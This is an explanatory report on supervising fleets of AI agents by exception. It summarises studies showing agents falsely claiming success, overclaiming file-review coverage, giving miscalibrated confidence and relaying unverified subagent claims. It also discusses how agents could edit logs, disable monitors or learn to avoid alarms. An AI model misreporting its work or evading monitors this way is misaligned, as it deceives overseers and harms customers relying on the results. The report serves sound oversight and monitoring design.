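# Preconditions for Management by Exception When Supervising Many AI Agents

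## What management by exception means and what it assumes

In management by exception, a supervisor leaves routine work alone and looks only at cases that a person or program has flagged as abnormal. *Organization Planning and Theory*, part of the Institute of Industrial and Systems Engineers' terminology, defines it as a style in which the manager sets a pattern of acceptable operations to leave time for the difficult problems that fall outside it. Factories and offices have worked this way for over a century. The idea has a new use now that one person can run dozens of AI agents at once. These agents are programs built on language models that carry out multi-step tasks by reading records, calling other software and writing messages.

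Suppose a supervisor at an online shop has forty agents handling refunds. Each agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, applies the refund policy, instructs the payment system and closes the case. If each agent closes ten cases an hour and a person needs three minutes to read one properly, the shop would need twenty people to read them all. If one case in twenty is marked as a problem and the supervisor sees only those, one person can just about keep up.

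In the simplest version of this set-up, the agent that handled the refund also decides whether the case has a problem. If the agent pays the wrong customer and then writes "refund completed", nobody will review the case.

### From Taylor's assistant to the supervisory computer

*To Intervene or not to Intervene* (Dekker and Woods, 1999), a study of air traffic control, traces management by exception to Henry Towne, who in 1886 urged his fellow mechanical engineers to treat the running of a works as a subject in its own right. Frederick Winslow Taylor, the engineer behind "scientific management", gave the classic statement of the idea in *Shop Management* (1911), where he called it the "exception principle". He began with the problem of a manager swamped by letters and reports, each of which he thinks he has to initial. Under Taylor's scheme, the manager receives only condensed summaries that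 compare current figures with earlier ones. An assistant first goes carefully through all of them and marks the departures from past averages or standards, both the especially good and the especially bad. The manager can then see in a few minutes how the business is doing and spend the rest of his time on policy and on studying the character and fitness of the important men under him.

Taylor's assistant was a separate person from the men whose work he reviewed, and he read every summary. The underlying figures, though, came from the workmen themselves. Taylor had them fill in their own time cards, which he thought better and cheaper than sending a timekeeper round, and the planning room built its cost and pay records from those cards. A man's pay went onto the pay sheet only after he had filled in his card correctly. Taylor also wanted the whole inspection system running smoothly before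 anyone pushed the men for more output, since otherwise quantity would probably rise while quality fell. So the early version of management by exception did use self-reports, but with many checks around them. An agent that marks its own cases has no such checks unless somebody builds them.

Half a century later, Bittel (1964) wrote a 320-page book on the method, *Management by exception*. According to Dekker and Woods, by the 1970s the method had a reputation for working on things as different as quality control, employee morale and financial ratios.

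In the same decade engineers applied the idea to machines and called it supervisory control. Sheridan (1976), in *Toward a General Model of Supervisory Control*, described a person who divides his attention among displays and occasionally sends new programs to a computer, while the computer keeps continuous direct control of a physical process such as a chemical plant or an aircraft. Inagaki (2018), in *監視制御とは*, a Japanese introduction to the subject, explains that the model has two computers. One is close to the process, controls it and passes signals about its state upward. The other interprets those signals and presents them to the person, which is the work the assistant once did. Dekker and Woods also make this connection, quoting the aviation researcher Wiener, who wrote in 1988 that "lower-level managers or computers flag exceptions". Business computing adopted the idea too. In a document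 from the punched-card era by UNIDO, the United Nations Industrial Development Organization, the computer compares actual figures with planned ones, allows for tolerance zones and then picks the level of management competent to deal with each deviation.

The assistant's independence partly survived this change, because a plant computer passes on temperatures and pressures that instruments have measured. Language-model agents write accounts of how well they have done, so a supervisor who relies on those accounts has the same agent acting as both workman and assistant.

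Levels 7 to 9 of Sheridan's ten levels of supervisory control, which Dekker and Woods reproduce, differ in when the subordinate informs the supervisor. At all three, the subordinate acts on its own. At level 7 it must then inform the supervisor, at level 8 it does so only if asked, and at level 9 only if it decides to. Refund agents that raise their own flags are at level 9. A supervisor can easily mistake this for level 7, because a steady stream of completion messages feels like being informed.

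### Anomalies and exceptions

Nobody can manage by exception without defining what the assistant, or the program that replaced him, should mark as one. Lewis (1976), in *Change Identification*, complained that the literature had very little to offer on this question, and defined an exception as "a significant change with an identifiable cause". The U.S. Army's *Management by Exception*, an article on logistics, describes the practice as setting limits, spending just enough effort to stay inside them, and concentrating on the items that exceed them. Both sources identify exceptions from numerical data.

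Dekker and Woods think this conflates anomalies with exceptions. They define an anomaly as behaviour of the underlying process that departs from the standard or from what people expect. An exception is a judgement about how well the others involved are handling the situation or will handle it.

A payment service timing out halfway through a refund is an anomaly. One agent waits, confirms in the ledger that the money did not leave, and pays once, so the supervisor has nothing to do. A second agent meets the same time-out, checks nothing, and tells the customer that the money is on its way. This is an exception because the agent is not dealing with the problem and gives no sign that it will.

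Anomalies are much the easier of the two to detect. A time-out leaves an error code, and a simple rule can pick out refunds of unusual size. Dekker and Woods observe that designers tend to reduce exceptions to threshold crossings like these, using whatever they can measure, and that it is far harder to account for how well the other agents will resolve the trouble. In the refund case, a rule that flags every time-out would send both of those agents' cases to the supervisor, one of them unnecessarily. It would also miss an agent that misread the refund policy while the payment system was working.

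They also object to the usual picture of a supervisor who waits for reports of difficulty. Studies of supervisory control and cooperative work found that effective supervisors go looking for information, both about the process and about how the other agents are managing it. This counts against the pure form of management by exception even when the subordinates are people rather than language models.

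### Where exceptions come from in a computerised office

The closest precedent for refund handling is order processing, which is also office work. *Exceptions and Exception Handling in Computerized Information Processes* (Strong and Miller, 1995) reports an on-site study of an anonymous Fortune 100 electronics manufacturer that took about 100,000 orders a year, each with some 250 pieces of information. Software assigned every component to a plant, set a shipping date and passed the order on. The process was supposed to need only limited human help, but the firm employed one hundred order processors to keep it going.

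Strong and Miller define an exception as any case that computer systems cannot process correctly without manual intervention. This is close to Dekker and Woods's sense, since it depends on whether the system can handle the case. Strong and Miller found eight major types of exception. Three types affected 1 or 2% of orders each, and the other five each affected between 10% and all of them, so every order needed manual intervention at some point.

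Some of these exceptions were ordinary mistakes, such as a salesperson specifying the wrong components. Others arose because the company had added and merged plants, but the program that assigned components to plants still followed the old logic. Still others came from conflicting goals. Official policy was first come, first served, but salespeople regularly phoned to ask for priority. They also submitted "soft" orders with details missing to meet their revenue targets, and manufacturing had its own reasons to start on those orders when it had no backlog. Random mishaps explain little of this, and a more capable program would not remove these causes. A refund desk faces similar exceptions when a returns policy changed last week or an account manager wants a loyal customer paid regardless.

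Two of the firm's programs failed in different ways. The configuration program, which worked out how the components of an order fitted together, handled 98% of orders correctly. For the other 2%, it reported that it could not produce a correct configuration and gave the technicians information about why. The plant-assignment program assigned a plant to every component without flagging its errors, so the order processors had to scan every line of every order. They did this fairly quickly because they knew the kinds of mistake the program made.

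Even with full inspection, about 8% of orders, or 8,000 a year, left the process with an exception that nobody had caught. Manufacturing found most of these later, and customers found others when deliveries were late or products did not work. Strong and Miller caution that studying a single site limits how far their findings generalise, and the percentages are certainly specific to that firm. But the mechanism is more general. One kind of error that arrives without a signal is enough to make people go back to reading everything, which removes the saving that justified management by exception.

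### The terms, on a hundred refunds

Suppose the forty agents finished 100 refunds. A separate program monitored them and flagged the refunds that looked wrong, and afterwards somebody checked all 100 in full. The numbers are invented.

| What happened | Tasks | Monitor flags | Monitor does not flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund correct, agent reports completion | 80 | 12 | 68 |
| Refund wrong, agent admits it or hands the case over | 8 | 6 | 2 |
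| Refund wrong, agent reports completion | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Refund wrong, agent closes the case without comment | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 100 | 24 | 76 |

A self-report is anything an agent says about its own work: a claim of completion, a stated confidence, a request for help. The eight failures that the agents admitted or handed over are honest failures. The other twelve are silent failures, which reach the supervisor with no error, no request for help and no admission. Ten of those twelve are also false successes, because the agent explicitly claimed to have completed the task. (How often real agents do this is a matter of measurement, and the rates vary a great deal.)

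The base rate of silent failure is the share of all tasks that fail silently, here 12%. Silent failures make up 60% of failed tasks, and confusing the two figures can badly distort an estimate of the supervisor's workload. Claim precision is the share of the agents' completion claims that are true, here 80 of 90, or 89%.

The program that watched the agents is an external monitor. Four rates describe it:

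- Recall is the share of real failures that it flags: 12 of 20, or 60%.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of sound tasks that it flags: 12 of 80, or 15%.
- Precision is the share of flagged tasks that are real failures: 12 of 24, or 50%.
- The flag rate is the share of all tasks that it sends to the supervisor: 24%.

The recall figure makes this monitor look more useful than it is. The agents had already admitted six of the twelve failures it flagged. It caught six of the twelve silent failures. The other six are escaped failures, meaning that the supervisor did not learn of them through any self-report, monitor or later check.

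Somebody also had to decide which refunds were wrong. A test oracle is any procedure for deciding whether a result is correct. For a refund, it might involve comparing the payment ledger entry with the order and the written policy. The verifier is the person or program that applies the oracle, such as an accountant or a script. Verifiers make mistakes. A verifier's false-accept rate is the share of wrong results that it accepts, and its false-reject rate is the share of correct results that it rejects.

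In ordinary operation nobody checks all 100 refunds, so the supervisor never sees this table. The supervisor sees only the 26 flagged cases, which are the eight honest failures and eighteen others. The remaining 74 go unopened, and six of them are wrong. To learn anything about those six, the supervisor needs an audit sample, which is a set of tasks chosen at random, flagged or not, and checked in full.

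### Four assumptions

A supervisor who manages forty agents by exception is relying on four things being true.

1. Trouble produces a signal that the agent does not control. If the only flags are the agents' own, all twelve silent failures stay hidden, however diligent the supervisor is.

2. Somebody measures the failures that escape. An empty queue looks the same whether the agents did well or the monitor missed everything.

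3. The flagged cases fit within what people can review. The opening example allowed for one case in twenty. At 26 in 100, the forty agents would send 104 cases an hour, which is more than five hours of reading for each hour that passes. A more sensitive monitor would catch more of the silent failures, but usually at the price of more false alarms, so efforts to secure the first assumption can easily break this one.

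4. The supervisor can still act when the flag arrives. A flag on a refund that is waiting for approval is worth a good deal more than a flag on money that left the account yesterday. Time can run out in less obvious ways as well: the air traffic controllers in Dekker and Woods's experiment found that by the time they had enough evidence to justify stepping in, they had few useful ways left of doing so.

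## How often agents report success when they have failed

Driverless taxis and AI agents can both work in large fleets with a few people supervising them, but a taxi company's staffing figures may be a poor guide for planning an agent desk. A taxi that meets a blocked road can stop and ask a person at a remote centre for advice, while a refund agent that has failed to pay a customer can write "refund completed" and open the next case.

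Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistance workers on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per person. This is slightly more than the forty refund agents in the earlier example.

The ratio works because the vehicles initiate contact. In February 2026 the US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote assistance operates. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, answered that a truck whose request gets no reply would make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo replied that a vehicle contacts remote workers when it meets an ambiguous situation, even if it could confidently proceed, and usually resolves the question itself before anyone answers. The workers do not monitor the vehicles, and Waymo plans its staffing from records of how often vehicles request help.

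If a refund desk planned its staffing this way, agents that never asked for help would appear to need no supervisor. Outsiders also can't convert the 43-vehicle ratio into a number of cases per person, because all seven companies refused to disclose how often their remote workers help, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. A refund that was never sent is also harder to notice than a stopped taxi, because it looks like any other closed case.

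Asking for help does not guarantee a good outcome either. The same report describes a Waymo vehicle that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote worker gave the vehicle incorrect information. Still, the vehicle had asked for help, which AI agents often fail to do.

### Customer-service agents that close unresolved cases

The closest research setting to a refund desk is tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. After each run, a program compares the final state of the system with the state the task required, regardless of what the agent told the customer. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) uses 9,876 runs from the benchmark's public leaderboard. They cover eight model families by the paper's count, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The final state was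 wrong in 1,730 of the runs.

In one of Advani's examples, an airline agent tells the customer that the reservation is updated and a $686 refund is on its way to their card, but the database has no record of it. To count cases like this, Advani searched the closing message of every failed run for two sets of patterns. One set matched claims of completion, such as "successfully" or "all set", and the other matched admissions, handovers and requests for permission, such as "I cannot" or "shall I proceed". Advani counted a message as a false success if it contained a claim and no admission.

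This gave 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 ambiguous runs, whose messages contained both kinds of phrase or neither. A human check of 200 runs, half labelled false success and half honest failure, matched the pattern-based labels 91.5% of the time. The check excluded the ambiguous runs, some of which are probably silent failures too, since a supervisor can't learn of a failure from a message with neither kind of phrase.

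False successes made up 45% of failures in the airline domain and 47 or 48% in retail (Advani gives both figures), but only 3%, or 15 runs, in telecom. Only in telecom can the simulated customer independently check the state of the system and see that a claim is false. If that explains the gap, giving whoever receives an agent's report the same access could be an easy remedy. Advani treats the explanation only as a hypothesis, because telecom is the only domain with this access and its tasks also differ from the others in other ways.

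The rate also varied widely between models. GPT-5.2 falsely claimed success in 13% of its failures, the two Claude models in roughly 30 to 35%, and Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview, which was trained to reason at length before answering, in 79%. A supervisor who changes the model behind the agents should therefore measure the rate again.

Advani repeated the count on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps for email, payments, music and shopping. The agent ends by writing "success" or "fail" into a database, so nobody has to interpret its wording. In 1,879 failed runs that ended with one of these entries, the agent wrote "success" 1,425 times (75.8%). These runs come from 2024 models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, so they are poor evidence of today's rate.

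### What a completion claim is worth

*CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that operate a desktop computer through its screen. The main agent, built on the model qwen3.7-plus, attempted 361 tasks from the OSWorld benchmark and fully solved 290. Its average score, including partial credit, was 82.9, compared with a human reference of 72.4.

Of the agent's 71 failures, 64 ended with a claim of success, six ran out of steps, and one was stopped by a content filter. The agent had an explicit action for declaring failure but never used it in about 9,100 calls. Some of the 64 tasks may have been partly finished, because Kumar and colleagues count any score below 0.99 as a failure, but in 61 of them the agent mentioned no obstacle.

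The agent claimed success 331 times and was right 267 times, a claim precision of 80.7%. It solved 80.3% of all tasks, so a supervisor who already knew its track record would gain less than half a percentage point of confidence from reading "done". The absence of a claim was only slightly more informative, since 23 of the 30 runs without one had succeeded.

UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a smaller and much weaker open model, had a claim precision of 44.9% on the same tasks. But it solved only 32.1% of them, so its success rate was almost 13 points higher on the tasks it claimed to have solved than on all tasks. That gap was far smaller for the stronger agent. Claim precision depends heavily on how capable an agent is, so a high figure does not show that the agent can tell when it has failed.

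Claims of success were probably more informative on tau2-bench. If every successful run also ended with a claim of success, 93% of all such claims would be true, compared with a success rate of 82% across all runs. The agents admitted many of their failures, which makes their claims of success more believable.

### Shares of failures and shares of tasks

Most of these studies report false successes as a share of failures. Multiplying by the failure rate gives the share of all tasks:

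base rate of false success = share of tasks that fail × share of failures that the agent reports as successes

The table does this for the runs of Advani and Kumar and colleagues. The AppWorld row includes only the two agent designs that sometimes wrote "fail", and only their 2,468 runs that ended with a status entry.

| Runs | Number of tasks | Tasks that failed | False successes, share of failures | False successes, share of all tasks |
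|---|---|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench, airline | 1,797 | 22% | 45% | 10% |
| tau2-bench, retail | 4,029 | 22% | 47% | 11% |
| tau2-bench, telecom | 4,050 | 11% | 3% | 0.4% |
| tau2-bench, all | 9,876 | 18% | 36% | 6% |
| OSWorld, stronger agent | 361 | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| AppWorld, 2024 models | 2,468 | 76% | 76% | 58% |

AppWorld looks better than OSWorld in the fourth column but more than three times worse in the last, because the 2024 models failed much more often.

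Confusing the two columns leads to bad plans. The forty refund agents close 400 cases an hour. At the overall tau2-bench rate of 6% of tasks, about 25 cases an hour would be false successes. Someone who misread the 36% as a share of all tasks would expect 142.

The mistake can also make an improving agent look worse. Suppose an agent's failure rate drops from 20% to 5%, while the share of its failures that it reports as successes rises from 50% to 90%. False successes have fallen from 10% of all tasks to 4.5%, so the supervisor is better off, although the agent now admits only a tenth of its failures.

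These rates exclude failed runs that an agent ends without comment. If all 361 ambiguous tau2-bench runs were such failures, the base rate of silent failure on that benchmark would be 10% instead of 6%.

### Forged confirmations and unread files

Payment systems and websites sometimes report that they have saved something when they have not. Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) deliberately created this situation in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*. They built 519 tasks on seven websites of their own and ran each task twice, once normally and once with a fault that a competent user could notice and work around. They checked the site's stored data to determine whether each task had succeeded.

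One family of faults returned a forged success response and left the server unchanged. An agent that receives such a response should reload the page to check whether the change was made. Six browser agents encountered this kind of fault in 504 runs and failed 70% of them, with rates from 62% to 94% depending on the model. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro was asked to return an item to a shop. It submitted the form, received the forged confirmation and declared the run finished at step 5 without checking the order status. The same agent had completed this task on the normal site.

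Across all the types of fault, 54 to 85% of the runs that an agent declared finished had failed. However, an agent ends a run by declaring it finished, and it can do so without claiming success. The websites were also broken by design, so we can infer little from this range about ordinary use.

The faults could be handled, though. When people tried 140 of the tasks, the faults lowered their first-attempt pass rate by 10 percentage points, while the six agents lost between 17.9 and 27.6 points on the full set. Two of the agents, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, declared only about 65% of their runs finished, while the other four declared nearly all of theirs finished. Despite this apparent caution, 55% and 58% of the two agents' declarations were wrong.

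An agent can give a false account of its work even when nobody has tampered with the task. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve recent models ordinary file-review jobs, such as checking a payments service before release. The files all fitted within the models' working memory, and the researchers asked each agent to report the scope of its review. They then checked the record of each run to see which files the agent had opened, leniently counting any file of which it had seen a single distinctive line.

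In 67.9% of 1,140 review runs, the agent did not open every file. It explicitly claimed full coverage in 52.8% of these incomplete reviews and did not mention the gap in another 27.5%. Claude Opus 5 had the highest disclosure rate, reporting the gap in 25 of its 61 incomplete reviews. GPT-5.6-sol reported it in 3 of 59.

The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed them at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file. Some of the runs with false claims may still have delivered what the user needed, because an unread file does not always spoil a review. The models in these runs are newer than those in Advani's, so the problem has not disappeared as models have improved.

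### Why agents claim success

In many runs the agent never checks the final state. The forged confirmations are the most direct evidence of this, and Advani found similar evidence in AppWorld. The action sequences that best predicted a false success consisted mostly of reading data. For instance, an agent would list payment transactions several times and then report success. Agents that admitted failure had more often tried repeatedly to change something, such as by placing the same order two or three times.

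Haste only partly explains false claims of success. On the easiest AppWorld tasks, agents made an average of 23 calls before a false claim of success and 37 before an honest failure. On the hardest tasks, they made more calls before a false claim (51) than before an honest failure (34). Some agents evidently work for a long time, fail, and claim success anyway.

More reasoning does not reliably reduce false reports of success. In the reasoning Advani read, Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview mostly argued that the requested action should have worked, then went on to inform the customer without checking the database. Advani limits this finding to the one model and benchmark.

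Kumar and colleagues saw a different pattern in their desktop agent. Its reasoning often recorded signs of failure that were missing from the report a supervisor would read. In one failed run, the agent wrote "At this point, I should declare the task as infeasible" in its reasoning, then reported the task as done. Phrases about changing approach or going in circles appeared in 83% of failed runs and 45% of successful ones, although failed runs were also 2.4 times as long, which gave such phrases more chances to appear.

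Some false reports of success come mainly from the scaffold, the program that feeds the model information and carries out its actions. Two of the four AppWorld scaffolds recorded "success" every time they recorded an outcome, 2,602 times in all. Advani left them out of the 75.8% figure because an entry that never varies cannot count as a self-assessment, but it would look like one on a supervisor's dashboard. Anyone setting up an agent desk can test for this in an afternoon by giving the agents a few impossible tasks and checking whether "fail" ever appears.

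Training may also contribute. Smyth and colleagues cite work suggesting that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts, makes models more sensitive to what they believe graders reward, including when graders seem to reward apparent completion over honesty. None of these explanations requires an intention to deceive, and Kumar and colleagues found no evidence of strategic deception in their runs.

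### Stated confidence and requests for help

A claim of completion is all or nothing. A supervisor might do better to ask for a probability and read only the doubtful cases. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) defines what such a number should mean. At step *t* of a task, the agent's confidence *c* should satisfy

c_t ≈ P(Y = 1 | h_t)

where *Y* is 1 if the task eventually succeeds and *h_t* is the history so far: the instructions, the agent's earlier actions and the responses to them. The definition uses eventual success because a long task has many valid routes, and it is often unclear whether a single step was correct.

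Estimates of a task's chance of success can be judged separately on calibration and discrimination. They are well calibrated if, for example, tasks given 80% succeed about 80% of the time. They discriminate well if successful tasks get higher estimates than failed ones. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores above a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

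*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 difficult programming tasks. After an agent wrote its code, a second agent built on the same model inspected the result and estimated the probability that it was correct.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
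| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

If an agent were merely overconfident and always claimed twice its real chance of success, the supervisor could correct for this by halving the number. Poor discrimination is worse, because rescaling can't separate good work from bad when both get the same scores. Under this standard form of review, 72% of the estimates for failed tasks were 0.7 or higher, so a supervisor who accepted every task with an estimate of at least 0.7 would have accepted most of the failures.

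Kaddour and colleagues also asked for estimates during the work. Confidence fell as the run went on in 71% of GPT cases and 97% of Claude cases, but by nearly the same amount whether the task eventually succeeded or failed. Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs worked better and cut the share of highly confident estimates on failed tasks from 72% to 45%. For GPT, however, it lowered scores on successful and failed tasks alike. With 100 tasks per model, the differences in AUROC between methods are too small to be sure of.

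*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports the same overconfidence and recommends using stated confidence to rank tasks, never as a probability. Expecting it to rank tasks reliably is still optimistic for the programming tasks above. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) got better estimates on eight benchmarks by training a separate, simple model on signals from the whole run, so the agent does not judge its own success.

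Agents do sometimes stop and ask. Advani's 753 honest failures include handovers to a human and requests for permission, and 79% of failures in telecom were honest. The desktop agent of Kumar and colleagues checked whether each task was possible before starting it. This check rejected 20 of the 27 impossible tasks and none of the possible ones, though the same model never declared failure once it was working on a task.

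One possible reason is that an agent tends to justify an action once it has committed to it. *Uncertainty Decomposition* offers this explanation for overconfidence in general. It fits a weak tendency in Kaddour and colleagues' results, where estimates made before the work began were slightly better at distinguishing success from failure than estimates made afterwards. But that may be because an impossible task is easier to recognise than a botched one. A refund desk could easily try a separate step that checks whether the policy and the order data allow the refund before any agent starts on it. That step would not catch an agent that goes wrong later.

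### Rates in real deployments

All the rates above come from benchmarks. A supervisor most needs to know what share of all tasks deployed agents falsely report as complete, but nobody appears to have published that figure.

The closest figure to a base rate comes from Tang and colleagues (2026), cited by Smyth and colleagues. In 20,574 real sessions with coding agents, inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58% of the episodes of misaligned behaviour. This is a share of misaligned episodes, not of tasks, so it does not show how often agents misreport their work. Developers are evidently aware of the problem. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic now scores its models for false completion claims, and that OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in its coding traffic.

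Real rates could be lower than the benchmark rates, because benchmark designers choose tasks that agents find hard. They could also be higher, because real records are messier than simulated ones and a returns policy can change without anyone updating the agent's instructions. Among recent models, the rate of false success ranged from 0.4% of tasks in telecom to 18% for the desktop agent. At those rates, the forty refund agents would report anywhere from one or two false successes an hour to about seventy.

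## Detecting trouble without relying on the agent's account

Because so many failures don't show up in the agents' own reports, the supervisor needs warnings from another source. An external monitor can supply them, but it isn't independent just because it runs outside the agent. For example, a script that marks a case as sound whenever the closing message contains "refund completed" relies only on the agent's claim.

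### Three tests of independence

A monitor is independent of an agent if the agent did not write the evidence the monitor reads, the monitor does not make the same errors as the agent, and the agent cannot change the monitor or that evidence.

When agents delegate work, a supervisor can easily lose track of who wrote the evidence. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic acknowledging that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". If the shop puts a lead agent in charge of the forty refund agents and it passes their reports upward, the supervisor is still relying on the refund agents' own account, in a tidier form.

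A monitor that otherwise works well can miss many errors if it makes the same mistakes as the agent. Suppose it catches 80% of ordinary slips, but half of all wrong refunds come from a returns policy that it and the agent misread in the same way. The monitor catches none of those, so its overall recall is only 40%. The risk is probably greatest when the same model serves as both agent and monitor.

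A checker can also pass its errors on to the agent. In the desktop system of Kumar and colleagues, the initial feasibility check missed seven impossible tasks, and all seven ended in a false claim of completion. In four of them, the agent correctly wrote in its reasoning that the task was impossible, but deferred to the check because its instructions told it not to second-guess that verdict.

The third test depends partly on permissions. An agent with write access to the log can delete a failed payment from it, and an agent that can edit its own settings may be able to switch the monitor off. Training can also undermine monitoring, though more slowly. If developers reward agents for runs that raise no alarm, the agents may learn to avoid alarms instead of failures. Kumar and colleagues therefore recommend never training an agent against its monitor.

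### Five signals, from weakest to strongest

| Signal | Written by something other than the agent? | Free of the agent's errors? | Out of the agent's reach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing message | No | No | No |
| Reasoning text | No | Partly, since it can record problems that the message omits | No |
| Resource use | Yes | Mostly, but it is indirect evidence | No, since the agent can work faster or slower |
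| Tool-call log | Yes | Partly, since it shows what the agent did and not whether that was right | Yes, if the agent cannot edit the log |
| State of the outside system | Yes | Yes, as a record of what happened | Yes, for records the agent cannot write directly |

The software that runs an agent counts its steps, seconds and tokens (the units of text a model produces), so the agent cannot misreport them. But these counts are little help in finding what went wrong, since an agent can finish quickly whether or not the customer gets paid.

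A tool-call log shows whether the agent ever called the payment system. It is weaker evidence of whether the call worked, because the logged response may be false, as it was for the browser agents that received forged confirmations. The log alone also can't show that the agent paid the wrong customer.

The payment ledger shows where the money went, whatever the agent wrote, but not every database entry is this reliable. In AppWorld, the agent's "success" was a database entry that the agent itself had written. A refund desk should rely on the payment provider's record and ignore any case-status field that the agents fill in. The monitor should also have read-only access. The feasibility check in Kumar and colleagues' system was meant to be read-only, but it could click around the desktop, and in one run it left behind a temporary file and an open application.

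Checking outside state takes work because somebody has to define the correct final state for each kind of task, which means building a test oracle. The state also may not be informative until the task is finished, so a monitor that must raise an alarm during a run usually has to rely on logs and resource use instead.

Another possible source is the model's internal representations, the numbers it computes while producing text, which *MCAIR* (2026) uses to monitor for false completion reports. An agent does not compose these numbers as it composes a message. They could still fail the second test, because a model that has misread the returns policy may represent the wrong refund as correct. The method also requires access to the numbers, which customers of a commercial model normally don't have.

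### How the CURA monitor works

CURA, the monitor that Kumar and colleagues built for their desktop agent, draws on most of the signals in the table. It uses no language model. After each step it updates six numbers:

- how often the agent's reasoning in the last ten steps contained phrases about changing course, such as "not working" or "try again", from a fixed list of sixteen patterns
- how unusual the step was in duration, output, length of reasoning and change on the screen, compared with steps of the same type in successful runs
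- how far the next screen differed from the prediction of a simple model fitted to successful runs
- how many tokens the agent produced
- how the agent's visits were spread over the different screens it had seen
- how new the current screen was compared with earlier ones, counted in reverse, because a run that stops reaching new screens is the riskier one

These numbers have different units, so the monitor converts each into a distance from normal. It subtracts the signal's usual value μ, divides by its usual spread σ, and sets the sign so that a larger number always means more risk. The step's score is the sum:

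S_t = Σ_j sign_j × (s_j,t − μ_j) / σ_j

A single odd step means little, so the monitor keeps a running total known as a CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, a method that Page published in 1954 for continuous inspection:

W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + S_t − k), with W_0 = 0 and k = 0.5

The alarm sounds when W_t reaches a threshold θ. Subtracting *k* at every step makes W_t fall toward zero while the run looks normal. Because W_t can't go below zero, a long, smooth start can't offset later signs of trouble and hide them.

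This example uses an invented run of five steps and the real threshold of 16.97, which Kumar and colleagues set for a false-alarm budget of 10%.

| Step | Step score S_t | Previous total + S_t − 0.5 | New total W_t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 3 | −1.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 8.0 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 8.5 | 17.5 | 17.5, alarm |

Kumar and colleagues set the threshold using only successful runs. They used one group of these runs to learn what normal steps look like and a separate group to test thresholds. They started with a threshold so high that almost no run would reach it, then lowered it in stages. At each stage they tested whether they could rule out an actual false-alarm rate above the budget α. They stopped at the first threshold where they could not, and kept the one before it.

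The test is strict. With a budget of 10% and 100 successful runs to try, a threshold passes only if four or fewer of them set off the alarm. If the true rate were 10%, four or fewer alarms would occur by luck 2.4% of the time, but five or fewer would occur 5.8% of the time, which is over the 5% limit. The procedure therefore gives this guarantee:

P(false-alarm rate ≤ α) ≥ 95%

Setting a threshold this way doesn't require examples of failure, but someone still has to know which runs succeeded. The agent's own reports aren't reliable enough for this, since about a fifth of this agent's completion claims were false. Kumar and colleagues used the benchmark's grader to identify the successful runs. A refund desk would have to check a few hundred cases in full before it could set a threshold, and the guarantee would hold only while the work stayed similar. When a stronger model was used for planning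 in the desktop system, the false-alarm rate tripled.

### What the alarm caught

At the 10% budget, the alarm sounded in 42.3% of failed runs (30 of 71) and 6.6% of successful ones (19 of 290). In the failed runs it caught, it sounded a median of 31 steps before the end. Some of the runs behind these rates were also used to set the threshold. Kumar and colleagues repeated the exercise 200 times with a separate group of successful runs held back for testing, and the alarm sounded in 41% of failed runs and 5.6% of successful ones.

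The guarantee covers only false alarms, not missed failures, as Kumar and colleagues make clear. A monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. Here, the monitor missed 41 of the 71 failures, which anyone who sees "certified" on a dashboard could easily overlook.

The missed failures were mostly short. If an agent accepts a forged confirmation at step 5 and stops, the running total has almost nothing to accumulate. Half of all failed runs lasted 23 steps or fewer, so a 31-step warning is possible only in the longer ones. Recall was 61% on tasks that involved several applications and 22% on browser tasks, and the alarm missed all five failures in the document editor and media player.

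Even a long run may not reveal trouble if the agent's plan was wrong from the start. In one document-editing task, the agent smoothly carried out a plan based on incorrect assumptions about style and scored 0.29. With the right content in the plan, the same agent scored 0.99. Nothing unusual in its behaviour distinguished the two runs. A refund agent that confidently applies last month's policy would also look normal.

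A much cruder signal did almost as well after the fact. The comparison again uses the AUROC, here the chance that a failure gets a higher risk score than a success. Suppose two failures score 0.9 and 0.4, and three successful runs score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The failure scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. But a supervisor who opened the two highest-scoring cases would find one failure and one success. The AUROC measures the ranking as a whole, not how many failures are among the cases a person has time to open.

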